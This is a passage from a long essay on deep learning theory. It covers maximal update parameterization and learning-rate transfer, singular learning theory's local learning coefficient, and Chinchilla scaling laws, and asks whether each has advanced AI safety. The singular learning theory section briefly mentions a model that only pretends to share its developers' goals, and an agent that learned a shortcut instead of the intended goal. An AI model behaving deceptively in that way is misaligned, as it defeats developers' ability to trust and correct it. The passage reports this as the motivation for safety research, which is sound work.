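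It is easier to decide whether these theorems deserve credit for safety advances than whether they count as deep learning theory. The procedure that certifies an image applies the theorem step by step, and without the theorem the majority vote would be another defense that a stronger attack might break. So the proof standard deserves credit for a safety tool, though a narrow one, whatever the theorem is called. The theorem on false statements deserves much less credit for the advice about benchmarks, because the simple argument about guessing supports that advice equally well.

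## A learning-rate rule for wide networks, derived in several ways

Large models are too expensive to train many times, so engineers want to choose the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This fails with the usual settings. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, and the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. They then used maximal update parameterization (muP), a set of rules for adjusting each layer's initial weights and learning rate to the width. Under muP, the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

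Theorists found muP by studying infinitely wide networks. But its central rule can also be derived with a few lines of arithmetic or from a toy network, or found through a series of experiments, so a supporter of any of the four standards can claim it. The rule is therefore a good case for asking what a theorem adds when people can reach the same result without one.

### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

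Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer of random weights is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. In 2017 and 2018 other theorists extended this to deep networks and then to training. A network with one hidden layer of n units is enough to show why the lazy and rich limits differ. Write its output as

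f(x) = c Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

where the sum runs over the units, φ is the nonlinear rule and c is a constant that depends on the width. At the random start, the n terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum grows only as √n. Setting c = 1/√n keeps the output at an ordinary size.

Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. Gradient descent moves every weight in a direction that helps, so the n contributions add up instead of canceling. If each weight moves by δ, the output changes by about c × n × δ, which is √n × δ. Each weight needs to move only by 1/√n, or about a thousandth in a network with a million units. In the lazy limit, as n goes to infinity, the change in each weight approaches zero while the output still changes by about 1.

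When the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation around the starting parameters θ₀ describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Fitting this linearized model to data is a form of linear regression. The result depends on the network only through its starting function and the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), which measures how much a training step on x′ also changes the output on x. Theorists can solve this regression and have used it to predict the test error of linearized networks accurately. But Simon and colleagues note that because the features stay fixed, linearized networks often lead to overly pessimistic estimates of how much data a real network needs. In some tasks, the lazy limit learns nothing useful. *Tensor Programs V* gives the example of Word2Vec, a method for learning numerical representations of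 words, where ordinary finite networks do far better than the limit.

If c = 1/n instead, the same arithmetic gives a change in output of about δ, so each weight has to move by an amount that doesn't shrink with the width. This is the rich limit, in which the output starts close to zero. Several groups worked out this limit around 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. They called it mean-field theory because they followed the distribution of all the units, much as physicists replace the forces between many particles with an average field. Geiger and colleagues extended it to deeper networks in 2020, as did Yang and Hu in 2021, whose version is muP.

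### The scaling argument

A unit inside a deep network of width n computes a weighted sum of n inputs, y = Σ wⱼxⱼ. The initial weights are random, so the products partly cancel, and weights of size 1/√n give a sum whose typical size doesn't depend on n.

Training usually relies on Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. As a result, each weight moves by about the learning rate η at every step, whether its gradient is large or small. The gradient for wⱼ is proportional to xⱼ, so weights with positive inputs all move one way and weights with negative inputs all move the other way. Multiplied by their inputs, the n moves have the same sign and add up:

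change in y ≈ η × n × (typical size of an input)

To keep this change the same at every width n, the learning rate η has to fall as 1/n. A learning rate of 0.004 at width 256 becomes 0.00025 at width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. Scaling it as 1/√n, like the initial weights, would instead give 0.001, and updates would have four times the intended effect.

Other layers need different treatment. A language model's embedding layer turns each token into a list of n numbers by looking up a row in a table. Because it doesn't sum over n inputs, its learning rate should stay constant as n grows. The output layer sums over n inputs, and muP gives it a learning rate that falls as 1/n and initial weights of size 1/n. muP also changes attention, the operation by which a transformer (the standard design for language models) compares tokens. Attention multiplies two vectors of length d, and muP divides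 the product by d instead of the usual √d, because training makes the two vectors correlated.

### What the other derivations add

*Tensor Programs V* includes a toy network that takes one number and returns one number, f(x) = (V · U)x, where U and V are lists of n weights. In the usual setup the entries of U have size 1 and those of V have size 1/√n. One step of ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ is a number that depends on the training example. The new network multiplies x by

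V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V

U·U is a sum of n squares, each about 1, so the output grows in proportion to the width. Dividing the learning rate by n fixes this, but it also shrinks the V·V term, which comes from learning in the input weights, until that layer contributes nothing. muP starts V at size 1/n and uses a learning rate of n for U and 1/n for V. Both terms then stay close to θ at any width.

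Anyone can check this in a few minutes, and it shows why one learning rate for all layers can't work. But the toy model has no nonlinearity and no layer with n inputs and n outputs, which is where the 1/n rule for Adam matters most.

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, covered deep networks with elementary linear algebra. (Simon later led the paper on learning mechanics.) They measured each weight matrix W by its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, they showed that activations and their changes keep an ordinary size if

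‖W‖ ≈ √(n_out / n_in) and ‖ΔW‖ ≈ √(n_out / n_in)

where ΔW is the change in one training step. This single condition replaces the separate rules for input, hidden and output layers. For a square layer both norms stay constant, which works out to initial weights of size 1/√n and changes of size 1/n.

The argument starts with a deep network without nonlinearities that takes one training step on one example. Yang and colleagues then added more steps, nonlinearities and larger batches, stating an assumption for each. The two important assumptions are that the batch size stays fixed as the width grows and that the examples in a batch don't cancel one another's updates. The researchers checked the alignment of updates in a network with hidden layers of 300 units and found that it held even for large batches. For Adam they still needed a fact about gradients from Yang's theorems, so the spectral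 argument partly depends on those theorems.

Those theorems, from a series of papers called Tensor Programs, establish that in a very wide network, at any point in training, the entries of an activation vector behave almost like independent samples from one distribution that a theorist can calculate. This holds even though training makes the weights and activations depend on one another, and it justifies adding up the n moves as the scaling argument does. Yang and Hu also proved that, within a natural family of scaling rules, every rule that trains the network without blowing up leads either to the lazy limit or to feature learning. muP is the only one under which every layer learns as much as it can without blowing up. The toy network shows that muP works in one case, but it can't rule out that another rule in the family does as well.

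The proofs came late, however. The original theorems covered ordinary gradient descent, and *Tensor Programs V* derived the Adam version by intuition, with a promise to formalize it. Yang and Littwin extended the theory to Adam in 2023, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) recounts. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first formal proof that the best learning rate transfers, for networks without nonlinearities. Under μP, the best learning rate in those networks approaches a nonzero constant as the width grows, while under the standard rules it falls towards zero.

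A theorem about infinite width doesn't explain why transfer is useful at finite width. The small model must be wide enough that its best learning rate has nearly reached the limit, but its loss must still be far from the limit, or there would be no reason to train the large model. *Tensor Programs V* did not explain why both conditions hold. In 2024, Noci and colleagues found that under muP the sharpness of the loss stays remarkably consistent across widths. This may be part of the explanation, since sharpness limits how large a stable step can be. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully account for how well transfer works in practice.

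Instead of deriving a rule, an engineer could train models of several widths, find the best learning rate for each and fit a curve. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek among those who have fitted learning rates this way. A fitted curve reflects everything the theory leaves out, such as datasets that grow with the model. But the experiments take a lot of compute, and the curve may fail outside the range of the fit. An engineer who varies only one overall learning rate will also not discover that the embedding layer needs its own.

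### Transfer from small models to large ones

*Tensor Programs V* tested muP by tuning a small model and copying its settings to a large one:

| Large model | Small model | Result with copied settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Median score 35.33 | 35.00 when tuning the large model directly with the same computation |
| Translation model, 211 million | 15 million | Median score 26.34 | 26.40 with the software's default settings |
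| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
| GPT-3 design, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with the original settings |

The translation scores measure overlap with human translations, so higher is better. In the first three cases, Yang and colleagues also copied settings without muP, and training diverged. For BERT-large, a language model from 2018, they tried 256 combinations of settings on the small model, which took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

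The GPT-3 experiment went from width 256 to width 4,096, and tuning used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The resulting model performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. In the table's comparison, however, the baseline used a different form of attention by mistake, and the new model ran at higher numerical precision because its training had kept diverging. The improvement from 2.03 to 1.98 could therefore have several causes. It is more impressive that settings tuned on a model 168 times smaller worked at all.

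They also ran the procedure in reverse. When a network of width 8,192 diverged midway through training, they copied its settings to a network of width 256 and reproduced the failure. In the small network they quickly traced it to attention scores that had grown too large, and they later confirmed the same cause in the large one.

AI companies adopted the rule. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that used versions of it, including Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. Kosson and colleagues also think some commercial models probably used similar scaling. Configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites the paper on transfer.

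### Does the rule work for the reason given?

Kosson and colleagues tested the scaling argument's main assumption, that updates line up with a layer's inputs. After a step on a single example, the update lines up exactly with that example's input. With a batch of B examples, the change in a unit's output on one example combines an aligned contribution from that example with contributions from the B − 1 others. If the examples are unrelated, each of the other contributions is weaker by a factor of about √n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, but their sum is about √B times as large as one of them. Their sum is therefore much larger than the aligned contribution when B is much larger than n. The experiments used language models with the LLaMA design, batches of 1,048,576 tokens, and layers with at most 6,144 inputs.

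muP assumes that updates act on the activations more strongly than the weights do, by a factor that grows as √n. This holds early in training, because the examples pull the weights in similar directions. But when Kosson and colleagues measured the factor, it quickly fell to about 1 at every width they tried. From then on, wide and narrow networks need updates of the same size relative to their weights, whereas muP makes these relative updates smaller in wide networks.

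Learning rates transfer anyway, and Kosson and colleagues credit weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. The shrinkage and the updates eventually balance, and the size of each update relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). If an engineer in the example above cuts η from 0.004 to 0.00025 and leaves λ at 0.1, relative updates in the wide network end up a quarter as large as in the narrow one. Also raising λ to 1.6 keeps ηλ the same, so relative updates end up equal at both widths.

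Several groups had already found that muP transfers well only with the second choice. Kosson and colleagues noted that this choice cancels muP's own scaling after the early phase. In their view, muP mostly acts as an extra warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it. To test this, they dropped muP's scaling and instead raised the learning rate exponentially at the start. Transfer was good, though the schedule could need tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. A long linear warmup worked less well. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research that found muP effective mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the weight decay.

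Kalra and Barkeshli reached a different conclusion, partly because their standard setup already divided the learning rate by the width in every layer, which included the 1/n rule for hidden layers. muP differed from this setup in four other ways. They tested all 16 combinations of these differences on language models with widths from 128 to 2,048, and found that nearly all of muP's advantage came from the embedding layer's learning rate. The standard setup matched muP when that rate was kept constant, and lowering the rate in muP made training erratic again, as in the standard setup.

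This supports the prediction in *Tensor Programs V* that lowering the learning rate everywhere would stop wide models from learning their word embeddings. The instability was surprising, since one wouldn't expect a layer that learns too slowly to destabilize training.

The two groups partly disagree about weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli got reliable transfer without weight decay in their most stable setups, and adding it did not make transfer reliable in the unstable ones. Kosson and colleagues also saw some transfer without weight decay, so the two groups may differ only in degree. Kalra and Barkeshli also found that weight decay made transfer less robust when they increased the training data along with the model. The number of training steps then grows as the square of the width, whereas the derivation of muP assumes it is fixed. They ran each configuration once, on a single dataset,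 with models of up to about a billion parameters.

Transfer sometimes fails. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), physicists using muP saw clear instability when they transferred the learning rate to large networks.

muP is still a success by the physics-style standard, because theorists predicted the transfer and then demonstrated it on models far larger than the ones they had tuned. It is less successful as an explanation. The scaling argument seems right about the start of training but wrong about much of the rest. This went unnoticed for several years because the predictions were good.

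### How much credit the theory deserves

In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan complained that learning mechanics had produced little of practical use, with muP as the notable exception. He added that engineers could have derived such rules from experiments or simple toy models. In the comments, he compared deep learning theory unfavorably with toy models of superposition and said that a multilayer linear network gives much of muP's scaling.

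The history partly supports him, since Yang and colleagues derived the Adam rule by intuition before anyone proved it. But equally simple arithmetic leads to the lazy scaling, which theorists studied for years. The theorems helped show which calculation to trust. Engineers also had good reason to look for such a rule, because their earlier guesses from small models were hit-or-miss, according to *Tensor Programs V*. But they may not have needed one until recently. Kosson and colleagues found that an image recognition network did well without muP's warmup effect, and they suggest this is partly why no one proposed such scaling until transformers became popular.

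Chan's partial retraction a few days later was about where muP came from. He had thought it was the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang. After reading more, he learned that a group at Google Brain had earlier studied how signals pass through wide random networks and proved special cases of Yang's main theorem. Yang had collaborated with a member of that group. Chan had missed this work because it was also called mean-field theory, and he thought he already knew that subject from the papers on networks with one hidden layer. He now saw a tradition that had made cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that held up in practice. He said he would point mathematically minded newcomers to it first.

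Chan did not retract his doubts about a general theory. He wrote that the mean-field work does not address the puzzles about generalization raised by the random-label experiment and by Nagarajan and Kolter. A reader objected that muP only keeps activations stable and seemed unlikely to lead to deep understanding relevant to safety. Chan agreed that muP by itself is not relevant to safety, except that it might discourage people from using the neural tangent kernel as a toy model, and he doubted that many safety researchers were doing so.

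That seems right on the present evidence. muP reduces the compute needed to tune large models, which helps anyone building them, but none of this work connects it to a safety tool, decision or warning. The closest it comes to a safety tool is a way to reproduce a large model's failure in a small one. Yang and colleagues used this on training runs that diverged, however, and a model can train smoothly and still behave dangerously.

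## Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators in Japan have developed over more than twenty years. Its theorems meet the proof standard, but they describe an idealized learner that nobody can run on a large network. More recently, other researchers have used the theory as an approximate model of gradient descent and tested its predictions by experiment, in line with the physics-style standard. Some of them work at Timaeus, a research group that wants to apply the theory to AI safety.

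### Degenerate solutions

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters, and raises or lowers each probability according to how well that setting predicts the data. The result is the posterior. Classical statistics describes this process well when different parameters always give different functions, so that the loss around the best setting is shaped like a bowl.

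Neural networks violate this assumption. If a unit replaces negative values with zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. Statisticians call such models singular. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has led much of the work applying the theory to neural networks, said in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that these symmetries are rather boring, because every setting of the weights has them. The theory is interesting because solutions differ in how much freedom they leave to change the weights without changing the output. For example, if the later layers ignore a unit, all of its incoming weights can change freely.

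The learning coefficient λ measures this freedom. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples with two parameters. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first region shrinks by a factor of 10,000 and the second by a factor of 10. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d parameters, λ is d/2, and any direction that leaves the loss unchanged lowers λ. A solution with a low λ is called degenerate, or simple.

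Lau and colleagues defined this quantity around a particular solution and called it the local learning coefficient. Because the coefficient describes one solution rather than the whole class of networks, the random-label experiment doesn't rule it out as an explanation of generalization.

### The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

The free energy F of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the weight that the posterior gives it, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Watanabe proved that for n samples

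F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest loss in the region. A rough argument shows why. A setting with loss L gives the data a probability of about exp(−nL), so settings more than about 1/n above the minimum hardly count. The remaining settings fill a volume of about n to the power −λ. Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula.

Suppose one solution has a loss that is higher by 0.02 but a λ that is lower by 10. The simpler solution pays 0.02n for its errors and saves 10 log n:

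| Samples | Cost of higher loss | Saving from lower λ | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 69 | Simpler |
| 4,000 | 80 | 83 | Simpler |
| 4,400 | 88 | 84 | More accurate |
| 10,000 | 200 | 92 | More accurate |

The two are equal at roughly 4,200 samples. The switch, which researchers call a phase transition, is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. At 4,000 samples the simpler solution is about 19 times as probable as the more accurate one, and at 4,400 the more accurate one is about 60 times as probable as the simpler one.

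In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) sets out the theorem's conditions for a mathematical audience. The samples must be independent, the loss must be analytic (equal to its power series around each point), and the loss's variation between samples must satisfy a mild bound. The formula also omits terms that stay bounded as n grows. These can matter at finite n. If they favored the simpler solution by 5, the switch in the example would come nearly 300 samples later.

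Watanabe also proved that the learner's expected error on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n. The classical figure is d/(2n), which would be very large for a network with a billion parameters. If λ is much smaller than d/2, a Bayesian learner can use a huge network and still generalize.

### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians have worked out λ exactly for only a few kinds of model, which *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists. For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate it by perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. Their sampler takes gradient steps on small batches, adds random noise to every step, and pulls the weights back towards the trained solution. The estimate is

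λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the solution)

With a million samples, the first factor, n/log n, is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of 72. The noise makes a perturbed setting's probability fall exponentially with its loss, at the rate n/log n. If the volume grows as ε to the power λ, integration then gives an average rise of λ log n / n.

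Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on networks without nonlinearities, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived the true values of λ, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also trained ResNet18, a standard image recognition network, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even in runs where the training loss had reached zero. But nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18, so these estimates can only be compared with one another.

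### A test on polygons

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the free energy formula on a toy network that compresses six features into two dimensions. Its solutions are regular polygons, with one corner for each feature the network represents. The researchers derived λ and the loss by hand. The pentagon has a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.06874, while the hexagon has a λ of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, each of which adds one half to λ.

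The formula predicted that the posterior would move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the move happened between 600 and 700 samples. This is a good result by the physics-style standard, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that the formula is accurate at so few samples.

They then trained the same network by gradient descent. The loss stayed on plateaus at values that matched the known solutions and dropped suddenly between them, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. However, they never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition they had predicted and confirmed for the Bayesian learner. They proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever gradient descent jumps from one solution to another, the posterior also makes that jump at some sample size,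 but the posterior may make jumps that gradient descent does not. For two of the jumps they observed, they could not determine whether the posterior made the same jump.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar transitions in a language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training, divided training into stages wherever the curve flattened, and then searched for changes in the model that matched the stages:

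| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learned to continue patterns that had appeared earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant found |

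A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to fit linear relationships to examples in its input. Its training also had five stages, and again none of the measurements changed in the last one. Runs with other random seeds had similar stages.

Because the researchers looked for changes after they had drawn the boundaries, some matches could be coincidental. They also left a causal test to future work, so they didn't show that degeneracy drives the changes, despite the paper's title. In both networks, the estimate of λ fell during some stages. This is consistent with the formula, since a simpler solution with the same loss has a lower free energy, but the usual account, in which learning moves from simple to complex solutions, doesn't predict it. The researchers call a full explanation an open problem.

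Murfet told Filan that preliminary work on a model with 160 million parameters had found stages much like these. He expects a large model to learn so many things at once that most transitions affect only some of its weights. Researchers have therefore begun to estimate λ for single components, for instance by changing the weights of one attention head while keeping the rest fixed.

### Doubts about the estimator

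Murfet was surprised that the estimator worked on linear networks, and he warned that such networks are less degenerate than real ones in important ways. On whether the estimates are accurate in language models, he said, "We have basically no idea about that." He trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute value.

Warning signs appeared even in small networks. For the most degenerate polygons, Chen and colleagues got negative estimates, although λ is always positive. The estimates were still in the right order. Their network also violates the theorem's conditions at the square solutions, where its loss isn't analytic. Researchers estimate λ throughout training, but λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one.

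*From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of sampling methods, found that the standard sampler can return plausible but wrong values with no obvious sign of error. A variant that adapts its step sizes was more stable and failed visibly when the steps were too large. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a rival measure that estimates the local volume directly. This avoids what the paper calls the "ad-hoc localizing term", which pulls the sampler towards the trained weights.

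Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how the one-billion-parameter Pythia model closes nested brackets. They first identified 26 attention heads and other components that do this job, without using singular learning theory. To check the result, they deleted the directions that seemed to store which brackets were open. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random directions hardly affected it.

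They then estimated λ for each of the model's 144 components. The ranking by λ correlated at 0.64 with the ranking by how much removing each component changed the model's predictions, so the estimates are somewhat informative about which components matter. In ordinary text containing brackets, where nobody had identified the responsible components, the correlation was only 0.16.

Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the sampler was no longer sampling near the trained solution. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected the pull and hardly depended on the loss.

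When they restricted the perturbations to a region where predictions stayed nearly the same, ordinary curvature explained almost the whole estimate. In one test, the leading correction to it was about 0.03%. The estimate also kept growing as they made the sampler more sensitive to small rises in loss, although in theory it should level off at λ. In effect, it counted the directions in which the loss curves more steeply than some threshold, and the count depended on that threshold.

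Researchers can measure curvature without singular learning theory, so these results make it less clear what the theory adds in a large model. Total curvature was also the measure that tracked the components' importance over training. The median correlation between changes in the two was 0.51, though much of that came from a trend shared by the whole model. However, Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimate of λ showed clear stage boundaries in their regression network, while standard measures of curvature did not. Ji and colleagues tested only one model on one artificial task, so the question is still open.

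### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Even a perfect estimate of λ would not make Watanabe's theorems apply to gradient descent. The theorems compare posteriors at different sample sizes, while an engineer follows one set of weights over time. The posterior can jump between distant solutions, but gradient descent has to move through the weights between them and may get stuck on the way, as it apparently did at the pentagon. The result on generalization concerns predictions averaged over the posterior, whereas engineers use a single trained network.

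In an online exchange in 2026, a reader suggested that singular learning theory had already explained why large networks trained by gradient descent generalize. Murfet disagreed. In his view, the theory shows that Bayesian learning with very large models doesn't have to generalize poorly, and knowing this would have spared theorists years of confusion. But Bayesian learning is not gradient descent, and even if the two were equivalent, showing that large models can generalize wouldn't explain why they do.

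Another participant added that the theory shows that networks strongly favor some solutions, but not why those solutions should be good. The objection is fair, because the error λ/n is small only if the solution that fits the real world has a small λ, and nobody has derived that from the structure of networks and data. The bounds that Finzi and colleagues proved for language models leave the same gap.

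Murfet nevertheless expects the gap to seem less profound in time. He thinks the posterior probabilities of different regions will prove to determine, to a significant degree, where gradient descent tends to go. If so, many qualitative conclusions from the Bayesian theory will also describe ordinary training. The best evidence for this comes from networks without nonlinearities, which learn the components of a task one at a time. Murfet told Filan that in these networks gradient descent moves through solutions of increasing λ, just as the posterior does. The polygon experiment also supports his view, apart from the missing transition.

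Mathematicians have begun working on the connection. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) derives a long-run distribution for gradient descent that resembles the posterior, adjusted for how easily training can reach each region. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies noisy training with a small learning rate. Levine lists the connection as an open problem even for linear networks. These networks plateau at saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions, so theorists must first decide what should replace λ there.

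### The safety program

In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus compared AI with early steam engines. Engineers improved the engines by trial and error, and after a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, Parliament recommended safety valves and pressure tests. A theory of heat came decades later. Hoogland wants a similar theory for neural networks. He acknowledges that treating gradient descent as Bayesian learning leaves a gap, but considers it a productive way to get testable predictions.

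His argument for safety starts from the fact that companies align models mostly by choosing their training data. Two models can behave identically in training but differently in use, for instance because one is only pretending to share its developers' goals. Hoogland and Murfet, who set out the program with others in *You Are What You Eat* (2025), hope to use the geometry of the loss to identify which algorithm a model has learned, so that developers can choose data that produces the one they want. They don't expect this to guarantee safety by itself.

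The research of 2025 and 2026 has mostly produced instruments for this purpose:

- *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) relates λ to how far a network can be compressed.
- *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measures how parts of a 14-million-parameter language model respond to small changes in the data. From 780,000 such measurements it recovers hundreds of patterns that the model has learned, from basic syntax to conventions of mathematics and code.
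- *Patterning* (2026) uses the same measurements, together with λ, to work backwards from a desired structure to training data.
- *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the method to agents that learn from rewards.

Ji and colleagues also cite an application to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores another model's answers during training.

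Levine points out that the theory does not guarantee that the favored solution is the intended one. He describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right, and it failed when the coin was elsewhere. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, they differ only in the λ log n term, so a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower λ, and more data of the same kind strengthens that preference. When the shortcut is simpler than the intended goal, the theory predicts this failure but does not prevent it. The prediction would still be useful if researchers could measure λ reliably enough to find such cases before deployment, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

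None of this work has led to a safety tool in use, a decision or a specific warning, so the theory can't yet be credited with a safety advance. The nearest prospect is an alarm that detects a new capability forming during training. Hoogland and colleagues note that, unlike other methods, this approach doesn't require researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. For the same reason, the alarm wouldn't show what had changed. In the 3-million-parameter model, the team identified the changes with measurements designed for each skill.

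## Scaling laws for language model loss

Engineers can usually predict the loss of a large language model before they train it by training many small models, fitting a scaling law to the results and extending the curve to the size they want. Scaling laws are the best-known fitted laws in deep learning, and AI companies have relied on them to decide how large to make a model and how much text to train it on. Nobody has yet derived these laws for large language models.

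### The formula

A power law has the form y = c/x^α. Multiplying x by 10 always divides y by 10^α, so the graph is a straight line on logarithmic axes. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss follows power laws in its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. With enough data, the exponent for parameters was 0.076, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%.

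Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put size and data into one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the added loss from using a finite model, and the third is the added loss from training it on finite text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

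They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the formula again, using 240 data points that they reconstructed from the colors and positions of dots in a published figure. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two sets of constants give these losses, in nats per token:

| | Published constants (2022) | Refit (2024) |
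|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Size term, A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by only 2%, but the data term in the first column is more than twice as large as in the second. This matters because engineers use the formula to divide a fixed computing budget between size and data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so an engineer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less text. That lowers the size term by α percent and raises the data term by β percent, so the best division makes α times the size term equal to β times the data term. With the refit, both products are 0.028, so Chinchilla was almost exactly the right size. With the published constants, they are 0.028 and 0.046, so the model should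 have been smaller and trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, and the refit about 20. Chinchilla had 20, which is also what Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods recommended.

The cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting error over their data points instead of summing it, and the fitting program stopped too early. They also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by more than a tenth. They reported that the exponent for the best model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. That narrow range was a warning sign, because Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

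### Conflicting advice on model size

A larger disagreement had already led AI companies to waste a lot of computation. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as the computing budget to the power 0.73, but Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of about 0.5. If the budget grows a hundredfold, the model should be about 29 times as large and train on 3.5 times as much text under Kaplan's rule, while both should grow tenfold under Hoffmann's.

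Companies followed the earlier rule for about two years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about one token per parameter. Chinchilla used roughly the same computation as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

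Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier result was due to the learning rate. Engineers usually lower it gradually over a training run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this suspicion with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's setup and then changed one thing at a time. These are their results on one of two datasets, where R² measures how well a power law fits the points (1 is perfect):

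| Setup | Exponent for model size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also counting the computation in the output layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
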